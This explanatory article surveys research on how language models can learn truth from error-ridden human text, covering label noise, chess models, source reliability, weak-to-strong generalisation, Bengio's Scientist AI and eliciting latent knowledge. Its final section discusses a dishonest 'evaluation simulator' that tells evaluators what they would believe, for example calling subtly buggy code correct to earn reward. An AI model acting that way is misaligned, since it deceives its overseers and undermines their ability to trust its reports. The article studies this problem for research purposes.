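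These scores are not comparable with the 58%, because guessing between two options gives 50% and the wording of the options provides clues. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test without using the question. Evans and colleagues replaced that test with the two-option version, but a 2026 analysis, *judging by the cover*, reached 68.9% on the new version using six features of the wording, such as the number of negations.

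Much of the real improvement probably comes from training after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI used these methods to make GPT-3 considerably more truthful soon after the benchmark appeared. In terms of label noise, developers add annotators who can check an answer before approving it, so the most common label is more often the true one. Prompts alone helped less, since they changed how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative. The gain from prompts therefore came largely from noncommittal answers.

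A model that has learned the truth may still not output it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the accuracy of a model's beliefs separately from its honesty in stating them, and finds that larger models have more accurate beliefs but are no more honest.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three networks to predict the next move in human chess games. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The training data contained the moves and result of each game, but no ratings or judgements of individual moves. Playing against a chess program, the first and second networks reached ratings of about 1,500, higher than any player in their data, as long as they almost always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability.

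That last condition is essential. With unlimited data, cross-entropy makes the network's move probabilities equal the average of the players'. If the network samples its moves from these probabilities, its expected result in any position is the average of the players' results. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network cannot outperform the best player in its data, assuming all players contribute equally to every position.

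Lowering the temperature changes this. A common way to sample at temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale so that they add up to one. At a temperature of one, the probabilities stay the same, and near zero, the most probable move is almost certain to be chosen. Since the probabilities are an average over players, choosing the most probable move amounts to letting the players vote.

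Suppose players find the best move in a position 40% of the time. In one case, their mistakes are spread evenly over 12 other moves, with 5% each. In the other, everyone who errs plays the same wrong move. The table shows how often the network finds the best move.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The vote therefore helps when the correct answer is the most common one, even if most answers are wrong. The right class survives label noise under the same condition, which requires no knowledge of the error rates. Lowering the temperature of the 1,000 network to near zero raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder, each in a different way.

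The 1,500 network did not play better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data varied too little, because a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player does not play like a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. But the other two networks also ended up near 1,500, so it may also be that a small network given only a list of moves cannot play much better than that.

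For claims, a low sampling temperature makes the popular answer more likely, whether or not it is true. If 80% of people accept a misconception, a model that has learned this proportion exactly affirms it 80% of the time at temperature 1 and 94% of the time at temperature 0.5.

### When experts write about what they know

A majority vote fails if most people share a misconception, but a model can still learn the truth if those who know it write more about the subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this skill selection. It distinguishes this from skill denoising, which works like a majority vote, and from skill generalisation, which means combining facts that no single person knows all of.

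For two experts a and b, they prove that a model trained on both can beat each of them only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

where r is the quality of an expert's answers on subject x and g is the share of the text on x that the expert writes. The better expert must, on average, write more. Suppose a tenth of people know the answer to a legal question and everyone else believes the same myth. If those who know write 20 times as much about it, they produce 2 correct statements for every 0.9 false ones, so 69% of the text is correct although 90% of people are wrong.

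Most label-noise methods assume that an annotator's choice of cases is unrelated to the annotator's accuracy. Writers break this assumption, which makes text more accurate when the people who know a subject write the most about it. But it can also make text less accurate, because people with eccentric theories often write about little else. If committed believers in a myth write 20 times as much about it as experts do, the text will be much less accurate than the population's beliefs.

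Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms with a network of facts about fictional entities, so that a model could not know the answers in advance. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and believed false versions of the rest, and GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on what they wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and erred independently, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. When the model sampled its answers at temperature one, it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

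In the selection experiments, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model got nearly everything right. As described, though, the experiments draw each expert's false beliefs at random, so they do not directly test the case where all the non-experts share a misconception.

It was harder for models to generalise to questions that required one fact known only to the first expert and another known only to the second. A larger model answered 34% of these questions correctly, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, while a simple guessing rule got 20%. Label-noise theory is of little use here because nobody has labelled these questions, rightly or wrongly.

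### Random errors and consistent errors

Misconceptions are often consistent with one another. Someone who believes in astrology, for example, can answer thousands of questions wrongly but in a consistent way. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models treat consistent errors differently from scattered ones.

The main experiment used 5,000 mathematical problems, including arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the experiment, and in the other they followed a false rule that applied to every problem of the same type. Krestnikov trained networks with between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

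Correct and wrong solutions were equally frequent, so a model that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would give the correct one a probability of 50%. Any preference for correct solutions would have to come from how a network learns.

The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the correct one gets the higher score. Krestnikov shows that this overstates the preference. Suppose there are 12 possible wrong answers to a problem, and the model knows that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which error will appear. It gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The correct answer wins every comparison, although the model considers a wrong solution just as likely as a correct one. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all possible wrong answers together:

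share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

The table gives the results on the training problems, in percent. A model that just reproduces the frequencies would score 50 in the first and last columns.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all wrong answers | Random errors: share against the one in the text | Random errors: comparisons won | Consistent rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
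| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model favors correct answers over random errors by 9 points. The margin is 28 points when the correct answer is compared with a single wrong answer, and 37 points when measured by the number of comparisons won. On a second set of problems, the correct answer's share was almost the same, at 59.4%. When the text contained four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was 36%, although correct solutions made up only 20% of the text.

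The low figures for small models are not evidence of a bias toward wrong answers. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on similar problems without errors, it still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen. The figures for the consistent rule are below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When the two solutions had the same length, the correct one got between 46.7% and 49.3%.

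Consistent errors therefore removed the model's preference for the truth, and when they outnumbered correct solutions, the model usually preferred them. It favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did.

These results fit the conditions from label-noise learning. Random errors leave the correct answer far more common than any particular wrong one. But if the errors follow a consistent rule and appear as often as the correct answers, the two answers are equally common. The text can't show which is correct, because a world in which the "false" rule was correct would produce the same text. A learner could choose between them only with a built-in preference, such as one for simpler rules.

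Krestnikov looked for a preference for simple rules and did not find one. In one test, the false rule added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication, and the table had between 1 and 64 entries. If models favoured simple rules, the correct answer should have gained more as the table grew. At 86 million parameters, its share against the wrong answer in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible wrong answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The model had failed to learn the larger tables, so it spread its probability over more wrong answers. The 55.6% is an exception to the main result, because the correct answer did better than chance even though the one-entry table is a single consistent rule. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

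### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov also varied whether a model could learn which wrong answer a problem would get. This test used larger models, with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. Except in the last row of the table, the share compares the correct answer with the same set of about 17 possible wrong answers, so differences in their number cannot affect the result.

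| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8 |
| By a calculation that the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1 |
| By two or three digits of the problem | 47.6–49.2 |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7 |
| By a single false rule for all problems | 49.3–50.7 |

Models gave the correct answer less probability as the error became easier to predict. This is instance-dependent noise, and early stopping and robust losses also fail against it.

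In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65% against the wrong answer that the one-digit rule selected. The rest of the probability went to other wrong answers. The 43–45% therefore doesn't show that the models preferred the false answer, and the model may just have been less sure of its arithmetic.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When the names were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", the models again showed no preference for the true version. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and real misconceptions coexist with other knowledge that may contradict them. What a model has learned about Paris provides some evidence against the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but a model trained from scratch on invented rules has no such evidence.

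### Learning which sources to believe

A model might also discount false statements by learning that their source is unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned the model on definitions, such as "xyz means Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the answers, and definitions from the second never did.

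They then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition came from the reliable source. The effect was small but consistent, and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. When the sources were right only half the time, the source of a definition made no difference to the model's answers. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time, the source mattered more than whether a particular definition agreed with the answers.

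Nothing in the second round of training rewarded the model for preferring one source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first round changed how later training affects the model. They found that training on a definition from the reliable source changed the parameters in a direction more similar to training on the matching questions than training on a definition from the unreliable source did. But when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from a third, previously unseen source than on those from the reliable one, a result that fits less neatly with their explanation.

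The experiment resembles Dawid and Skene's method in that a source gets more weight when it agrees with other data. It has the same weakness, because sources can agree and still be wrong. The experiment was designed so that the questions and answers agreed with the reliable source. On the web, a site that repeats popular misconceptions would also agree with much of the other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. Their data were artificial, so the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is unknown.

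A model that can identify the more reliable sources may still repeat claims from unreliable ones. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models invented documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. The models could identify which sources were more reliable and were instructed to ignore untrustworthy ones. But when a single dubious document contained the answer to a question, four of the five models in the main comparison repeated it more than 90% of the time. The fifth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the source.

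The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the dubious one. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was wrong 1% to 7% of the time. GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, was wrong 10% to 34% of the time. The models therefore used their knowledge of the sources mainly when two sources disagreed. Most claims in a summary have only one source, and in those cases the unreliable document influenced 24% to 79% of o4-mini's summaries.

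Newer models still have trouble with contradictory documents. Liu and colleagues asked three of them to write reports from web pages that disagreed. In GPT-5.4-Mini's reports, 51% of claims were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements lowered this only to 50%.

Pointing out the specific conflicts helped more. It raised one small Gemini model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 85% to 89%. In one case, however, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer after reviewing the conflict, because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing gum was illegal. The model followed a majority that was wrong, like the chess network that falls into a shared trap.

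### Learning from a weaker model's labels

A pretrained model may already represent the truth better than the people who label its answers. Whether it copies their mistakes when trained on their labels matters for supervising very capable AI systems, whose work people may be unable to check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a weak model in place of the human labelers.

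They trained a small model on correct labels and used its predictions to label new cases. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on these faulty labels, and for comparison fine-tuned another copy on correct ones. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 84%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

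Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging a text's sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

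With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, and do no better. The gains therefore depend on stopping well short of a perfect fit. The explanation is probably similar to the one for the linear classifier of Zhu and colleagues, which used features learned without labels and did well on photographs with noisy labels. Pretraining gives the student features that make the correct answers easy to represent, while the supervisor's mistakes don't follow a regular pattern in those features. A short fine-tuning run therefore teaches the student the task before it learns the mistakes.

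Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. In further experiments with different kinds of error, students generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

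The supervisor's errors depended on the case, which made it difficult to know when to stop training. Under uniform noise, accuracy on held-out noisy labels peaks at the same time as true accuracy, but here it did not. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student's predictions matched the truth more often than they matched the labels it had learned from. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Like early-learning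 regularisation, it relies on the student's first predictions being right, so it would also strengthen a misconception the student had acquired in pretraining.

Later theory reaches similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification and finds that the main obstacles are the supervisor's errors and the training objective. For the student to do well, the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and the student must not train for too long. For numerical predictions, the paper proves under certain assumptions that the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Researchers can measure this disagreement without true labels, but it guarantees improvement only if those assumptions hold.

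Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results could be too optimistic for human supervisors. The pretraining text already contained human answers to similar tasks, so the students needed little help to produce them, whereas knowledge beyond human level may be harder to bring out. The students may also have had no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes, which would make those mistakes hard to copy. But a misconception shared by human supervisors probably appears many times in the pretraining text, so the model can easily predict when people will repeat it.

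## Treating human statements as reports of hidden facts, 2025 and 2026

Ordinary pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts what people wrote. The model may represent whether a claim is true, but the loss doesn't measure this. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a model that has a separate variable for the truth of each claim and treats human statements as evidence about that variable. They call the design Scientist AI and first proposed it in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, directs the research at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit building Scientist AI.

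The paper mainly argues that such a model would have no hidden goals. But it also requires the model to be accurate about the world when most of the model's data are human statements, and learning the truth from such data is the problem of label-noise learning.

### Two variables for every claim

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Before training, a process called contextualisation rewrites the training text as two kinds of records. A factual observation gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. For example, if the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record states only that the website claimed this in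 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

Most text, including greetings and expressions of taste, is represented as communication acts. Factual syntax, which names no speaker, also expresses hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor therefore has one variable for "this source said that X" and another for X, and a user can ask about either. In the running example, people accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If a claim is 40% likely to be true, the Predictor should give 0.54 for "a person will accept this claim" (the noisy posterior) and 0.4 for the claim itself (the clean posterior).

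Training on a communication act has three steps:

1. A second model, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could explain why the source said X, such as the speaker's motives. It must include X itself.
2. The Predictor estimates how likely these hidden statements are, and how likely the communication act is if they are true or false.
3. Training adjusts the Predictor so that the hidden statements explain the observed records better.

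If the truth of the claim is the only hidden statement in the example, an assertion raises the claim's probability from 40% to (0.9 × 0.4)/0.54, or 67%. If the source were equally likely to assert the claim whether it was true or false, the assertion would leave the probability at 40%. The Predictor's conclusions about facts thus depend on its estimates of how sources behave, and it has to learn both from largely the same records.

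The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, written

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the dataset of n records, x the context and y the statement in question. The prior P₀ covers causal models, which are programs that describe how facts and statements bring one another about, and it favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning on the data gives more weight to the causal models that predict the records well. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers equal P_n. Dawid and Skene's method, by contrast, settles on one best-fitting set of error tables. A posterior averages over every explanation that fits, so it can express doubt about which is right.

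### Whether the hidden variable means "true"

A variable named "the Earth is flat" may not represent the shape of the Earth. When one annotator copied another, the hidden class in Dawid and Skene's model came to represent the copied annotator's opinion. Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions to rule out such outcomes. They support both with informal arguments and describe them as premises to test.

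One of these, which they call factual latent dominance, is that with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically use facts about the world to explain what people say. The main argument is that the world generally causes people's beliefs, so a model that includes the facts predicts statements better than one that starts from the statements. A single fact about a chemical compound can also explain what many authors wrote about it in different contexts, which a model without that fact would have to explain case by case. Facts also constrain each other in a way that statements don't, since two people can make statements that contradict each other.

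The other assumption is that the Predictor will interpret factual statements in their intended sense, or remain uncertain when the sense is unclear. The argument for it is that one shared representation is the most compact way to store both a hidden fact and the content of people's claims about it, because the same words name both. That representation also has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A variable with an unintended meaning might fit a few of these, but explaining the rest would take a longer description.

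Logic excludes some unintended meanings that label-noise models cannot. Dawid and Skene's model fits equally well if every label means its opposite. But suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Reversing all three truth values makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is impossible. Majority opinion can also be inconsistent. If one person accepts both A and B, another only A, and a third only B, then most people accept A and most accept B, but only one in three accepts "A and B". A variable that stood for majority opinion would therefore violate the rules of probability, which the training loss is supposed to penalise.

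These checks would not exclude a variable that stood for what a well-informed, consistent writer would believe. Such a variable would be logically consistent, keep its meaning across translation and agree with most measurements. It would differ from the truth only where such writers are wrong, and in those cases it would explain their statements more directly than the truth does. Compression could then favour either meaning, depending on how many measurements bear on the disputed claims. This possibility is inferred from the paper's definitions, and the paper's argument about compression does not address it. Bengio and colleagues say that forcing the Explainer to include X helps keep truth separate from what people say, but that the variable's meaning still depends on its connections to everything else in the model.

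Research on ordinary language models shows that a rival meaning is a realistic possibility. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) summarises studies that found a direction in models' internal activity separating true statements from false ones. It describes truth in this sense as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Changing the activity along this direction makes a model's answers more truthful, so a representation can track the majority and still be useful for common facts. Those models had no labels for communication acts, so Scientist AI might learn something different.

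In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design, Bengio said this part of the plan could prove hard. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.) He said he had arguments that the meanings would not drift but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested checking them against how a normal language model interprets the same statements. That would catch a variable that had come to mean something unrelated, but it is a weaker check for drift towards what people would say, because a normal language model learns to predict what people would say.

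The paper proposes further tests, such as comparing answers to factual and communication-act versions of a question, rephrasing and translating questions, and trying topics where the data contain almost no verified facts. A Predictor that had learned the rival meaning could pass most of them. A sharper test would withhold the verified answers to claims that even well-informed writers get wrong, then ask the Predictor about those claims.

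### A set of requirements

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. Sorting the data may be harder than their definitions suggest. Their paper reserves factual records for measurements, program outputs and proofs, yet its example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but scientists inferred them from many measurements, and Bengio and colleagues elsewhere treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. Even a temperature reading usually enters a dataset because somebody reported it.

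Whoever makes these decisions is supplying clean labels. Wrongly recording a claim as a communication act loses some evidence, but wrongly recording it as a fact gives it a probability of one, which no contrary evidence can lower. According to the paper, such errors are likely to be rare. It recommends quality checks on the data and more caution in safety-critical uses.

The design also has little experimental support so far. The paper leaves experiments to future work and suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data could provide early evidence, although the Predictor itself would not start from such a model. LawZero calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies'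 models. Bengio told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that an early version would probably not satisfy all the mathematical conditions. LawZero still describes Scientist AI as under development and does not appear to have published an experiment that tests either assumption.

### Which conditions hold for text

Bengio and colleagues do not use label-noise theory, so the comparison in this table is an inference from their definitions. It covers five conditions that label-noise methods commonly rely on. Most methods need several of these conditions, and none needs all five.

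| Condition | What text offers | What fails | What Scientist AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are better than chance | Most writers are right about most everyday facts | Most writers can be wrong about a misconception | Measurements and logical links that can contradict a majority |
| Sources err independently | Many authors, places and periods | Writers copy each other and learn from the same teachers | Names, venues and dates that may reveal copying |
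| Errors are unrelated to the particular claim | Misprints and slips of memory | Some claims are more tempting than others, and some writers lie | Hidden motives and beliefs that can explain an error |
| Some cases are certain (anchors) | Proofs, program outputs and measurements | Few exist for history, psychology or politics | A separate syntax that marks verified facts |
| Each case has one true answer | Dates, quantities and physical events | Matters of taste and vague or contested words | Records of opinions as communication acts only |

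Assuming that the world causes people's beliefs is weaker than assuming that their reports are better than chance. The first assumption implies only that reports depend on the facts, which is also true of reports from people who are reliably fooled. Scientist AI would have to get the missing information from links between claims. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even if many people said the Earth was flat, the model need not believe them. The existence of a group with false beliefs would explain what they say and also fit everything else we know about the planet.

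One measurement can therefore outweigh many statements. Suppose the statements alone make a claim 80% likely, or odds of four to one. A measurement then gives a result that would occur 1% of the time if the claim were true and 90% if it were false. The odds become 4 to 90, and the probability falls to 4%. A standard label-noise model treats claims as separate cases and cannot use this evidence. But such evidence helps only if it is available and conflicts with the error. In Krestnikov's experiments, wrong answers that all followed one rule did not conflict with each other, and models showed almost no preference for correct answers.

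Dates and sources could help the Predictor detect copying. In the running example, the claim is 67% likely to be true after one assertion. A second independent assertion raises this to 86%, but a copy of the first leaves it at 67%. If the second text appeared a day later with the same wording, the Predictor could infer that its author had copied the first. But records rarely show what an author had read, and two people may repeat the same mistake because they both learned it at school, without ever having seen each other's writing.

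The design can still work when errors are specific to a claim, because the hidden statements can include reasons why people get that claim wrong. This flexibility has the same drawback as allowing a separate transition matrix T(x) for each case. A model that can explain people's errors more freely can infer less about the truth from their statements.

Whether the condition of one true answer holds depends on contextualisation. Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and they do not guarantee that the Predictor will converge to moral truth. But a person or program still has to decide whether "this tax is unfair" gets a truth variable. If it does, and people apply different standards of fairness, the Predictor might treat the smaller group's standard as a mistake, as Dawid and Skene's model does with standards of toxicity.

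### What verified facts add

People have made claims about some verified facts, so their errors on those facts can be counted directly. Suppose 500 true claims and 500 false ones have verified answers, and people accept 450 of the true ones and 150 of the false ones. The acceptance rates are 90% and 30%, with standard errors of about 1.3 and 2 percentage points if the judgements are independent. These estimates don't require any of the unverified claims to be certainly true or certainly false. Comparing sources on the verified facts also shows which ones share mistakes, which is the best evidence of copying.

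For label-noise learning, this is the strongest part of the design, because the verified answers supply information about the errors that unchecked reports lack. But text provides less information than the example assumes. Hired annotators accept or reject every claim, while writers mostly assert what they believe and don't mention the rest. Counting how many of a writer's assertions were correct shows how often an assertion is true, whereas the transition matrix contains how often the writer asserts a claim when it is true.

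The two can differ even if the writer's judgement stays the same. Suppose a writer considers equal numbers of true and false claims and asserts 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Then 75% of the assertions are true. In a field where only a fifth of the claims considered are true, the same rates make only 43% of the assertions true. A Predictor that applied the 75% figure to this field would overestimate the writer's reliability.

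The error rates themselves probably differ between fields as well. Suppose people accept 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones in mathematics, but 80% and 60% in politics. If 64% of people accept some political claim, the rates from mathematics give it a probability of

(0.64 − 0.05)/0.90 = 66%

while the correct rates give

(0.64 − 0.60)/0.20 = 20%

These rates are invented, but we have good reasons to expect real ones to differ. A proof can expose a mathematical mistake, and mathematicians have little to gain from repeating it. A false political claim may be hard to check and may help the person who makes it, and supporters of the same party often repeat the same one. Verified claims are also a biased sample, because people verify what is easy to verify, so error rates measured on them may underestimate the rates for other claims.

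A Bayesian model could allow for some of this by learning how much error rates vary from field to field. If people accepted between 2% and 40% of false claims across ten fields with verified answers, the Predictor should be uncertain over a similar range in an eleventh, rather than assume the average. But if people make more errors because nobody can check them, data from the ten verified fields cannot show how many more.

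Bengio acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that for most topics of interest, such as what people want or how societies work, the data contain only communication acts. His answer is the forced truth variable, which makes the Predictor assign a probability to the underlying claim. This guarantees an estimate, but the estimate can only be as good as the evidence connecting the claim to something verified.

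### The Bayesian reply and its limit

Supporters of the design can reply that the truth need not be identifiable. If the data do not show whether a claim is true, the posterior should remain uncertain, and a cautious system can decline to answer. Bengio and colleagues recommend uncertainty or abstention whenever the data only weakly determine the meaning of a factual statement. The same reply applies when the data do not determine how often people err.

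Whether a Bayesian model remains uncertain depends on which explanations it includes. In the earlier case, 800 of 1,000 people accept a false claim. A model that assumes independent errors and the rates of the running example multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 3 for each acceptance (0.9/0.3) and divides them by 7 for each rejection (0.7/0.1). It ends with odds of more than 10²¹² to one in favour of the false claim. The calculation follows Bayes' rule exactly, but the model excludes the possibility that people are unusually bad at judging this claim.

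Scientist AI's prior is broad enough to include that possibility. The paper requires every causal model to have a positive prior probability and assumes that at least one of them is correct. A true claim that 20% of people wrongly reject then explains the reports as well as a false one that 80% wrongly accept, so

posterior odds = prior odds × 1

The same holds whenever the data determine some quantities but not others. As reports accumulate, the posterior narrows to a single value for each quantity they determine, such as the 80% acceptance rate. For everything else, it approaches the prior conditioned on those values.

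The result is uncertain only if the prior was. Under a common form of the preference for short descriptions, each extra bit halves a model's prior probability. If explaining why most people fall for a false claim takes ten more bits than explaining why a fifth of them miss a true one, the odds favour the false claim being true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. Its posterior probability is then 99.9%. If the Predictor has already learned from other cases how misconceptions spread, the explanation might need only one extra bit, and the probability would be 67%. Both bit counts are invented, and we could not tell from people's judgements of this claim which was appropriate.

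The paper's guarantees do not cover this problem, because they compare the Predictor with the posterior instead of the world. For instance, Bengio and colleagues prove that as training continues, the Predictor will rarely be nearly certain where the posterior is not, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior. They call this property epistemic caution. A Predictor that is 99.9% sure of a misconception still has this property if the posterior is equally sure. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a bad prior or insufficient data can make the posterior wrong.

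Bengio's talk offers a way to ask about uncertain matters, but it has the same limit. The user asks whether the posterior probability of a harm lies between, say, 0.9 and 0.95. Enough computation can find a definite answer, but that answer describes the posterior. The paper's convergence result for true and false statements applies to those deducible from the observed data, and the paper notes that most statements are not.

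Even so, the Bayesian approach handles missing information better than several standard label-noise methods. Maximal denoising, for example, picks the noisiest explanation that fits and reports its probabilities, ignoring the other explanations. A posterior can keep the alternatives, and researchers can vary the prior to see how much the answer changes. If a claim's probability moves from 67% to 99.9% between two reasonable priors, the text alone is not enough to determine whether the claim is true.

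### The model that answers as a human would

Even a system that has worked out the truth might not report it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its trainers cannot check. One failure they described is the human simulator, a system that works out what a human would believe and gives that as its answer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues use the term evaluation simulator, because the judge that scores the answers need not be human.

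The evaluation simulator closely resembles a classifier that has learned the noisy posterior. Training rewards the simulator for predicting the evaluator's judgement and the classifier for predicting the annotator's label. This comparison is an inference, not a claim by Friedl and colleagues, and it has a limit. A classifier trained on noisy labels may never have learned the clean posterior, but the transition matrix is enough to recover it. The evaluation simulator may already represent the correct answer, so the problem is getting the system to output it.

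Friedl and colleagues model the system and its surroundings as a network of causally linked variables, including the system's answer, which is a decision, and the training reward. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. The reward can depend only on what the evaluator observes, so if the evaluator cannot tell whether code has a subtle bug, the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.

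One of their theorems covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. In that case, every system that earns the highest reward under all changes in conditions is an evaluation simulator, and therefore dishonest. For example, if the evaluator always approves code with a certain kind of bug, calling that code correct earns more reward than answering honestly. Unpredictable mistakes may do no harm, since the honest answer can still earn the most reward on average. Research on label noise similarly distinguishes scattered errors from systematic ones.

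The impossibility theorem holds even when the evaluator is perfect during training. Suppose engineers correctly label every program in the training set but would miss subtle bugs in harder programs. A system that reports whether the code is correct and a system that reports what the engineers would conclude give the same answers in training and earn the same reward, but they differ on the harder programs whose bugs the engineers would miss. A training method that does not favor either of two systems that do equally well in training may produce either one, so no such method can guarantee an honest system.

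The theorem covers training methods that do not favor any one of the systems that perform best in training over the others. It does not show that a dishonest system is likely, or that no training method could work. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. Relaxing the first two assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires an environment with a single decision and a single reward, where the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward. It holds for almost all such environments.

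Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to Scientist AI, citing its 2025 version. It is less clear that the results apply to the 2026 design. Their definition of honesty concerns a single best answer, so they would have to adapt it for a Predictor that reports probabilities. In theory, Scientist AI's loss also distinguishes the Bayesian posterior from human opinion. The loss must be zero only at the posterior, so a Predictor that imitated human answers to factual questions would have a positive loss wherever those answers differ from the posterior.

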